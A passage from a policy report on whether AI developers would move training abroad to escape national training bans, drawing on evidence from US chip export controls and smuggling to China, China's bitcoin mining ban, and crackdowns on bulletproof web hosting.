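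Outside the United States and China, a large developer has few places to rent compute. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a displaced developer might be able to outbid other tenants. It would still need enough chips in one place, though distributed training, which splits a run between several sites, may reduce that need.

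Electricity affects the choice of site mainly through the wait for a connection. Doubling the price of power would cost the modelled American centre $441 million, or less than $40 million a year if spread evenly over the model's 12-year life. A training run lasting a few months would incur only a small part of that.

Staff tie a company to its home country only if that country's law also covers the work they do there. To move, the company would then have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, and the best of them could find work at a rival instead.

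Lenders usually want certainty before construction starts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that developers who borrow often must secure the money in advance, and that delays can force them to renegotiate or end the deal. A lender would also have to consider whether the host might adopt its own ban before the loan is repaid, so r and G matter over many years. A tenant that needs the machines for three months has much less reason to worry about a future law.

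Moving can expose a developer to theft, because the finished model is a set of files on the host's machines. Heim and colleagues give cloud companies a central role in protecting such files. A country chosen for weak enforcement may also have weak courts, or a government that wants a copy of the model. War is another risk. If conflict in the Middle East delayed projects in the Emirates by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth in the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

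A developer does not have to train its models where its customers are, but large sales at home keep q high under a market-based law like the EU Act.

### Who could afford to move

A frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most powerful models, would find it hardest to leave. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips, about a sixth of all the AI computing power delivered to customers by then. Few countries could offer that much on one site, so the laboratory would probably have to build a new one. The American sites that Epoch tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The laboratory would also leave behind offices, executives and customers that the home state could still reach. It is more likely to obey the law or lobby against it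 than to move, unless it already has a large cluster under contract abroad or a pause at home has left it with no new models to sell.

A smaller firm needs only about $14 million of rented chips for a run just above 10^25 FLOP, by the rough calculation used earlier for fines. Suppose the firm faces a $15 million fine, with p at 50% and q at 10%. Moving would cut its expected fine by $6 million, and the extra expense of renting a foreign cluster over the network could easily be less than that. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so raising the fine to $600 million would make little difference to a firm worth $20 million. Small firms with mobile founders and few customers at home are the most likely to move.

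State-backed developers have little reason to move abroad to avoid penalties at home, because the government that would punish them is also their sponsor. Their p is close to zero, so moving saves them almost nothing. They might still go abroad for chips or power, but their sponsor would have to accept that another government could seize the machines and the model on them. A sponsor that has publicly agreed to a pause, however, might prefer a site abroad that it could disown. It would probably be weighing military or diplomatic advantage, which is hard to measure in money.

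Criminal groups could seldom afford a large run anywhere. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months and cost about $140 million in rent. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch can identify them from the cooling equipment in satellite images, although the images do not reveal the tenant. A group that wanted a dangerous model could steal or modify an existing one for much less. This work needs few machines and can move at almost no cost, so a law aimed at large training runs would hardly affect it.

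### Flight to lax countries or compliance for market access

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects companies to move abroad, creating what his subtitle calls a "global archipelago" of corrosive AI. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits through Guernsey. Shipowners already escape costly rules by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia. Nussbaum argues that digital assets will be even harder to control than large ships, which anyone can track.

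The comparison holds better for running AI models than for training large ones. A shipowner can re-register a ship and keep using it on the same routes, so C is small. The firm in Nussbaum's example needs only enough machines to run a text generator, but a frontier developer would need a new site that costs billions of dollars. Nussbaum accepts that the most effective systems belong to large firms with much to lose, but expects models to become smaller and spread to less constrained organisations. That may well happen, but a law with a compute threshold covers only large training runs, which remain expensive to move even if small models become more capable.

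Even crimes that are easy to move do not always move when enforcement increases. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of concentrated police patrols, seven of which found significant falls in crime. The review found that crime did not materially shift to the surrounding streets, and in some cases it fell there too. This is only weak evidence that companies would not relocate, because a company with lawyers and a global choice of sites can plan a move far better than a street offender.

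Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a dilemma for governments. If each country makes its own rules, companies can exploit the differences, but if governments insist on their rules everywhere, they split the market. A summary of the work by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describes this as a game in which a government regulates and companies either comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces its law more aggressively, including abroad, and companies can respond by leaving the market.

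The government's second move in effect raises q, and companies may anticipate it. Lancieri and colleagues expect more compliance when companies fear that enforcement will escalate. A developer choosing a site therefore has to estimate q over the life of its investment. In the invented example, a company that expects q to rise from 10% to 30% before its training run ends would stay at home, even though moving would be worthwhile at 10%.

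The opposite prediction is that companies will follow a strict law to keep access to a large market. When making several versions of a product is expensive, they may adopt the strictest standard everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple did this with USB-C chargers after the EU required them. If a state can close its market to a model wherever the company trained it, q in the formula is almost as high as p, and moving saves almost nothing, however lenient the host.

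But a company will comply to keep access to a market only if the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta left China rather than obey its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe because of legal uncertainty. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, and expect countries to insist on their own rules on matters such as computing infrastructure while cooperating selectively. Fear of losing a market also wouldn't stop a company from moving its training run abroad to avoid a purely site-based ban, such as the French one imagined earlier, because the company would keep its customers.

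Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though national rivalries would work against them. Each new member would raise C by leaving companies with one fewer host, and could raise q by helping the home state gather evidence and collect fines. Heim and colleagues likewise think that several countries must adopt oversight through cloud companies, or AI work will migrate to places with looser oversight. Which countries join would matter more than how many. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a club without the United States would leave most of the potential hosts outside its rules.

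## Where did AI computing go after the United States restricted chip sales to China?

Chinese AI companies responded to the US restrictions by renting computing power abroad, mostly in Malaysia, as far as anyone can trace, but also in Japan and Australia. Smugglers also brought large numbers of the restricted chips into China.

These moves are the nearest parallel to companies escaping a training ban, although training itself was never an offence. The Chinese government was best placed to punish ByteDance or Alibaba, but it wasn't trying to stop them. A Chinese company renting a cluster in Johor risked losing access to it, while a company escaping a criminal ban in its own country would also risk its assets and its executives' freedom. Developers would therefore probably be less willing to move in that case than this episode suggests.

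### From buying chips to renting them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its most powerful AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it designed to stay just under the new limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Chinese companies could so keep buying powerful chips at home. Allen testified to a US House of Representatives committee that Nvidia's sales in China over the following year were more than $9 billion. Former officials told him that the government had recognised the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023.

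That month Commerce dropped its test of how fast chips exchange data, which chip designers had found easy to get round. It also lowered a limit on total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,600, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia released a weaker chip, the H20, which Washington restricted in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

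The October 2023 rules also stopped suppliers from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules left unclear whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company was holding them "for" that company. Most of the industry assumed that it was not. The National Law Review (2026) describes such rental as ostensibly lawful, at least as the US authorities enforced the rules then. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the opposite view, that the 2023 rule had always required a licence if a Chinese company is the main user of the data centre. If the courts agree, chip suppliers or hosts broke US law in some of the relocations that had looked lawful.

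| Date | Change in the US rules | Lawful ways left for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrictions on the A100 and H100 | Buying the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Restrictions on the A800 and H800, and on chips sent to other countries for Chinese companies | Buying the H20; renting abroad, as most people understood the rules |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on the H20 | Renting abroad, on the same understanding |
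| Late 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers | Buying the H200; renting abroad, on the same understanding |
| November 2026 | Explicit licensing of large-scale rental abroad | Buying permitted chips; small rentals; larger ones with a licence |

Renting chips abroad became attractive as this list of permitted chips got shorter. In the first year, a Chinese developer could buy an H800 and train at home. After October 2023, it had to choose between using a much weaker chip at home and renting the best ones abroad.

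### Chips and data centres in South-East Asia

After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips, according to The National Law Review. Nobody appears to publish consistent figures by country and year, so the evidence consists of figures for single quarters, companies and places.

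Malaysia shows the clearest signs of a shift. It imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, between February and April 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an estimate that this equalled 13% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, but says the chips' final destination is unclear. NationGate, the only company in South-East Asia that assembles Nvidia's chips into AI servers, increased its sales by 720% in 2024, to $1.6 billion. Fortune (2025) attributes most of that growth to the company's data-computing business. The sixfold growth in contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor began at about the same time.

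Billing data are a poor guide to where computing takes place, because many multinational companies buy through a Singapore office and install the machines elsewhere. Companies in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter of its 2025 financial year, which led to suspicion that Singapore was passing chips to China. But less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore, a Singaporean minister told parliament (Malay Mail, *As share price dives, electronics services provider NationGate denies involvement*, 2025). Import data are also a poor guide if the chips are later re-exported.

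### Which Chinese developers went abroad

The evidence on individual developers comes mostly from the press. In November 2026 Democratic senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes her complaint that the Commerce Department had left this route open despite repeated warnings. Alibaba had remote access to servers in Malaysia until the new rule, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Insider's *Фигурант расследования о скам-центрах в Камбодже связан с поставками чипов Nvidia* (2026) ("Figure in Cambodian scam-centre investigation linked to supplies of Nvidia chips").

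Tencent turned to Datasection, a Tokyo marketing-software company that had recently moved into data centres. Datasection bought 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a site near Osaka and ordered 10,000 of the newer B300 for one in Sydney. Sources told the Financial Times that Tencent was the main customer for both, under contracts worth more than $1 billion. Datasection confirmed only that it had a "large customer", according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* ("Japanese neocloud Datasection will provide China's Tencent with tens of thousands of sanctioned Nvidia chips").

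These chips would be enough for a very large training run. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so if the B300 trains models at least as fast as the B200, Datasection's 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. By the rough calculation used earlier, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The 36,000 chips in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster could do it in just over a month.

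A company with access to chips has not necessarily trained models on them. Tencent and ByteDance both have customers outside China, and some of the capacity surely goes to running finished models for them. Few outsiders can tell how much of a tenant's computing goes to training and how much to running models, and a regulator enforcing a training ban would have the same difficulty.

### Chips smuggled into China

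Smuggling brings chips into China from countries where their owners may lawfully have them. The developer can then train at home instead of moving training to rented chips abroad.

Three sources estimate how much smuggling took place. RCR Wireless reports a figure from US officials. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, modelled smuggling for a single year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total up to the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as several H100s.

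| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | To mid-2025 | 25,000 chips | None given | Not explained |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Probabilistic model extrapolating from known cases |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | None given | Total from indictments and investigative reporting |
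| Epoch AI, full estimate | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) | Estimate that allows for undetected smuggling |

The officials' figure now looks far too low. They gave it to Bloomberg in the summer of 2025, when reporters had found Chinese plans to install 115,000 restricted chips in the deserts of Xinjiang. People who knew the black market doubted that any network could supply so many. Within a year, Epoch AI had found evidence of more than twice that much computing power in missing or diverted chips. The later date and the unit explain some of the difference, since one B200 counts as more than two H100s, but they could hardly explain a gap of more than tenfold.

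The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates are easier to reconcile, because their ranges are wide and Epoch AI covers a longer period. CNAS put smuggled chips at 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's central figure would amount to about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

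Many companies bought smuggled chips even though they could rent the same ones abroad without apparent legal risk. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that smuggled processors sold in China for several times their retail price, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Buyers who pay that much must have a strong reason to keep the machines in China. Likely reasons include running finished models close to their Chinese users, keeping their work secret, and complying with Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad. A government that cuts a country off from advanced computing should therefore expect some developers there to obtain hardware illegally, even if they could move their training abroad.

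US prosecutors have pursued people and companies that illegally ship chips to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export, and the owner faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors charged two other men with conspiracy. Tom's Hardware reports that tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips were sent to China, which is consistent with the official total because the total includes attempted exports.

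In a larger case in 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, of working with a South-East Asian company and brokers to divert servers to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), the company is based in Bangkok and plays a leading role in Thailand's national AI programme. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the servers were worth billions of dollars and that Alibaba was one of several final customers.

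By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a statement from the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These are charges, not convictions, and most of the cases are probably too recent to show what sentences American courts will impose. Seventeen defendants is a small number even compared with the lower end of Epoch AI's range, which suggests that people moving chips into China before 2026 were unlikely to be prosecuted.

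### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. US investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China, which would be a crime. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and American prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Shenzhen gaming company. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that in March 2023 the company changed its owner and name, and Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, became its managing director. That same month, Washington blacklisted Inspur, a Chinese server maker, for allegedly assisting the Chinese military. The Business Times' *Alice Huang’s links to the chip underworld*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed grew out of a search by some of Inspur's Chinese clients for a new source of chips. This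 account comes largely from unnamed people who knew of the arrangement.

Inspur's part-owned American subsidiary was not on the blacklist. It changed its name to Aivres and kept trading with Nvidia, which concluded that Aivres met the export rules. Aivres later appeared as the server supplier in ByteDance's Malaysian project and was also Megaspeed's main supplier.

Megaspeed's purchases grew quickly. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, and it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In 2025 The New York Times reported purchases of about $2 billion. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count at least $4.6 billion of imports between 2023 and November 2025, covering 136,000 chips (Crypto News Navigator reposted the findings). The Financial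 Times also counted $4.6 billion, but for the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix alone, between December 2024 and December 2025. The two $4.6 billion totals probably include many of the same shipments, so adding them would count those shipments twice.

US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 136,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. One Malaysian site had reserved 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, but its owner told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned the space to another company, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Megaspeed had other sites, so this does not prove that chips went missing. Indonesian police who raided a local subsidiary in 2026 found server racks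 with no processors in them, NDTV reports. The chips could have gone to China, to another data centre or back into storage.

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and Singapore began its own in February 2025. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records that May, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry.

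Megaspeed said in a statement first issued in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*). The Malaysian ministry disputes this and says it never cleared Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary (The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026)). In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and check its compliance. The results could settle much of the argument about capacity if the firm publishes them.

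Chinese companies were clearly involved with Megaspeed, but their role is harder to establish. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment as security to Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, according to corporate records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The pledge does not prove this, because a customer that has paid in advance for computing power might also ask for security over the machines.

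Other evidence points to Shanghai. Loan documents from 2025 and 2026 describe a data centre there, with ties to Alice Huang, that holds servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. It has always been illegal to ship these chips to China without a US licence. A company at the site confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed. According to The Insider, an earlier Bloomberg report had traced some servers from Megaspeed to a data centre in Shanghai. But according to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the Blackwell hardware to the site.

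On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. The six include Megaspeed's parent, its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries, and Apex. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will normally refuse applications to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

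The timing was largely due to a scandal. Earlier that month, news broke of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing rejects. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained in public that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. Commerce acted within two weeks, after an investigation of about two years. It had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

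By then the business may already have moved to another company, Novagate Cloud. The team around Alice Huang turned to Novagate after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Insider. Novagate registered in Singapore a few months after the block, and one of its Malaysian units received at least $300 million of equipment with Nvidia chips in the first five months of 2026. If the report is right, blocking Megaspeed shifted its trade to a new company in the same two countries, and the data centres did not have to move. This is much easier than finding a new country.

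### Weak laws or capable hubs?

Johor, the Malaysian state bordering Singapore, had land and power available when Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all announced multibillion-dollar investments in Malaysia in 2023 and 2024. These American companies could legally buy Nvidia's chips at home, so they were not there to get round the export rules.

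The restrictions better explain who rented the machines. Chinese developers could not lawfully install the best chips in their own data centres after October 2023. The Malaysian figures rise from 2024, when the substitutes designed for China had become much weaker. That timing fits a response to the law, as does DeepSeek's decision to keep training in China with the chips it had in stock. But demand was also rising worldwide, and there are too few annual figures to tell how much of the growth was due to the restrictions.

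Some Chinese companies might have kept their computing abroad even if the United States had lifted all its restrictions. After the US government allowed sales of the H200 to China, analysts at Bernstein Research suggested that Chinese technology groups might still prefer foreign cloud services to buying the chips, ServerNews reports. Companies that rent computing do not have to raise capital for a cluster or replace the chips when better ones appear.

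Developers rented computing in Osaka and Sydney, even though Japan and Australia are close US allies with capable regulators and courts. The US restriction applied to the sale of chips, so renting them appeared as lawful in Japan as in Malaysia. Data centres in the United States were also outside the export rules, because chips installed there had never left the country. Tencent could therefore choose a host that had a cluster available, without looking for a weak legal system. Datasection says that both Nvidia and the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips, and it can end the contracts if the US rules change.

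A ban on training would leave developers fewer countries to choose from, depending on which governments adopted it. If Japan and Australia did, a developer in Tencent's position would have to look among the countries that had not. The Chinese experience suggests that nearly all the work would go to those with large data centres, because only they would have clusters ready to rent.

The host country's law probably mattered more to smugglers. Malaysia let companies import AI chips without a permit, and until July 2025 it did not require one to re-export them. Even so, the known cases also involve Singapore, which has a reputation for strict enforcement, and companies in the United States. All three countries have a large lawful trade in the same servers. A country with weaker laws but no data centres would have had little reason to import billions of dollars' worth of servers.

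## Where did bitcoin mining and criminal web hosting go after crackdowns?

China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021, and within months the United States was the largest mining country. Many Chinese miners also seem to have kept mining in secret. Web hosts that knowingly serve criminals have had less need to relocate. After a crackdown, they or their customers tend to reappear under another company's name, on servers in ordinary data centres.

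Bitcoin mining and criminal web hosting are useful comparisons for AI training because both need computers, electricity and an internet connection, and neither needs customers nearby. China's ban on bitcoin mining is especially relevant because it forbade the activity itself, whereas the US chip rules only restricted supply. Chinese authorities enforced the ban mainly by closing sites and cutting off their power, so it is better evidence about bans than about prison sentences.

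### Measuring where miners are

Bitcoin miners use purpose-built computers to guess the solution to a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one of these computers guesses correctly and earns its owner new bitcoin. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

The best-known figures for bitcoin mining by country come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines and share the winnings. The Cambridge map uses the internet addresses of machines that connect to the few pools willing to share data. Those pools ran less than half of the network, and The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* also notes the sample's limits. An address can point to the wrong country if the traffic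 passes through a server elsewhere. Ireland ranked fifth in August 2021 with 4.68% of the world's mining, but there was little sign of large mines there, so rerouted traffic is the more likely explanation.

| Share of world hashrate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| China | 75.5% | 46% | Near zero | 21.1% | 14.1% |
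| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | Below 3% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 15.5% |

The first four columns are Cambridge figures. The pre-ban figures are from Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* and Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*. The Blockworks article also gives the August figures. The January figures are from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column is from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Hashrate Index, an industry data service, combines pool data with data on the trade in mining machines and the software they run, so small differences between its figures and Cambridge's mean little.

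Cambridge's latest release, in April 2025, used a survey instead of pool data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 firms, which together had 48% of the world's hashrate. The United States accounted for 75.4% of the activity they reported, according to Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*. This figure cannot be taken as the American share of world mining, because a miner working secretly in China is unlikely to answer a survey from Cambridge. But three-quarters of 48% is about 36% of the world's mining, so the American share can hardly be much lower than Hashrate Index estimates.

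### How much mining left China?

Mining was already leaving China before the ban. China's share fell by almost 30 percentage points between September 2019 and April 2021, a shift The Block links to the growing role of institutional investors in North America. Comparing 2019 with 2022 would therefore overstate the ban's effect.

China's ban on bitcoin mining cut the world's hashrate by more than a third in the early summer of 2021, as Chinese mines switched off. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that by the end of August the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia.

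The US share of bitcoin mining had doubled in four months, mostly because the global total shrank when Chinese machines went offline. If China's 46% had disappeared and no other country had added machines, the US share would have risen from 16.8% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%. The actual shares were only 3 to 4 percentage points higher, so few Chinese machines can have been running abroad by August.

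Most of the real growth came over the next five months. By January 2022 the world's hashrate had passed its old peak. Mining outside China must have grown by at least 46% since April 2021, and American mining must have more than doubled. Some of this growth came from equipment moved out of China and some from new equipment, but the country shares don't show how much came from each. The ban reduced total mining for only about half a year.

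Bitcoin's design helped mining recover. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, miners elsewhere earned more for the same work and had an immediate reason to expand. AI developers would get no such automatic reward if a rival had to stop training, although they might gain some of its customers.

China's share had also rebounded, from almost nothing in August to 21% in January. Cambridge attributes this to covert mining. Many miners probably never stopped and only hid their location during the first weeks of the ban, since an outlawed industry is unlikely to have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in five months. If so, less mining had left China than the August figure suggested.

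Covert mining has continued in China despite the ban, even though it uses a great deal of electricity and the government has firm control over the electricity companies. Hashrate Index put China at about 145 EH/s in late 2025, roughly as much as the entire world had in early 2021. Power consumption has probably not grown in proportion, because newer machines use much less electricity for the same work.

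Bitcoin mining stayed about as concentrated after the ban as before it. The three largest countries had 71% of world hashrate before the ban, 72% in January 2022 and 67% in late 2025. The ban changed which country came first but did not scatter miners across dozens of small havens.

### Lenient law, cheap power or secure property

The miners mostly went to a few countries with plenty of electricity. Mining was legal in most of the world, so lenient law cannot explain much about why they chose those countries.

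Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China, so miners could bring in machines by lorry. Its share of world mining had already grown almost sixfold before China's ban. The new demand contributed to electricity shortages in autumn 2021. The grid operator first rationed miners' power and then, in late January 2022, cut them off. A 2023 law required miners to have a licence and restricted their use of the public grid. By late 2025 Kazakhstan was not among the six largest mining countries, so its share was below that of Oman, which was sixth with 2.9%. The earlier fall in its share, up to January 2022, is weaker evidence of decline because the world total was growing quickly, and Cambridge Judge Business School cautions that a country can lose share without mining less.

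The United States was a more dependable place to mine. Alexander Neumueller, the lead author of the Cambridge survey, told Fox Business that it had the right mix of capital markets and access to energy. American miners clustered in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where they could borrow against their machines, sign long contracts for power and expect courts to enforce them. According to a University of Cambridge summary of the survey, miners' top concerns were energy prices and regulatory uncertainty, both of which had made Kazakhstan unattractive.

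Bitcoin mining does not require secure property rights, however. Russia's share of global hashrate was 17.2% in the third quarter of 2026, second only to the United States at 36.7%, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Few foreign investors would trust Russian courts to protect their property, but cheap power seems to be enough for a miner whose machines cost little and pay for themselves quickly. An AI developer with billions of dollars invested in one building would have to worry more about having it seized.

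### McColo and the return of spam

"Bulletproof" hosting is the trade name for knowingly renting servers to criminals and helping them stay online despite complaints. McColo, a hosting company in California, served several operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send spam.

McColo operated for years in a country with strong courts and police before its commercial suppliers stopped it. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) recounts that they did so after the Washington Post showed them the results of an investigation.

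Spam fell at once. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, measured a drop of about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted messages only after their filters had removed the most obvious spam. At the British internet provider that Clayton studied, one filter rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day to non-existent addresses before the shutdown and about 50,000 afterwards. When McColo then regained a connection for a few hours, its botnets started sending spam again until the new supplier cut McColo off too, which is strong evidence that the shutdown caused the fall.

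The drop in spam after the McColo shutdown lasted about four months. Spam began to rise after two weeks and was back at its old level by late March 2009, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Duncan's *Spam Levels Rising After McColo Shutdown* reports Google's estimate that volume had risen 156% since the shutdown, close to the 150% needed to reverse a 60% fall. Operators had spent part of that time building new botnets. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam fell temporarily in 87% of the regions that sent it.

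These figures measure the spam that people received. They show how quickly the business recovered, but not where its operators rented their next servers.

### Where MaxiDed's servers stood

Seized records are much better evidence of location. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, arrested two men and took more than seven years of business data. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed the data in *Platforms in Everything*, with help from the Dutch police.

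MaxiDed was legally registered in Dominica, a Caribbean island known for offshore banking, but it put its customers' servers where there were data centres. Most of the servers rented for abuse were in Moldova, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. The top twenty countries also included France, Germany, Switzerland and Japan, but not Dominica.

MaxiDed could do this because it owned almost none of the hardware. It ran a marketplace where 14 merchants resold servers from 394 generally legitimate hosting companies. Fifteen of these companies supplied half of the servers sold for abuse. Noroozian and colleagues doubt that pressuring those fifteen would have achieved much, since the merchants had hundreds of other suppliers. Customers bought only a fifth of the packages that openly allowed abuse, so supply exceeded demand.

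Customers paid little extra for hosts that tolerated abuse. The median physical server cost $146 a month if the host allowed abuse and $95 if it did not, although packages for the riskiest activities cost about three and a half times the ordinary price. At most 23% of servers in any risk group were shut down early. Customers with the riskiest business usually rented for only a month at a time, and those who were cut off lost a median of six days' use. Their C was close to zero in the earlier formula for when moving is worthwhile.

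According to the records, MaxiDed made about $280,000 in profit on $3.4 million of revenue over the whole period, before paying for staff or offices. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made it unprofitable. They expected the merchants to survive the shutdown by moving to other marketplaces, but did not have the data to test this.

### Sanctions and seizures in 2025 and 2026

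On 20 May 2025, the European Union imposed financial sanctions aimed at Stark Industries, a large web host that security researchers had linked to Russian cyberattacks. The sanctions covered two Moldovan brothers and their company, PQ Hosting, which ran much of Stark's network.

News of the plan had leaked on 8 May. By 16 May the network had a new legal owner, also in Moldova, and on 29 May the business announced a new brand run by the Dutch company WorkTitans, according to a timeline by webhosting.today (2026). GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* reports that some of the Russian infrastructure went to a Moscow company. Recorded Future, a security company quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), judged that the changes were probably meant to hide who owned the network and keep it running.

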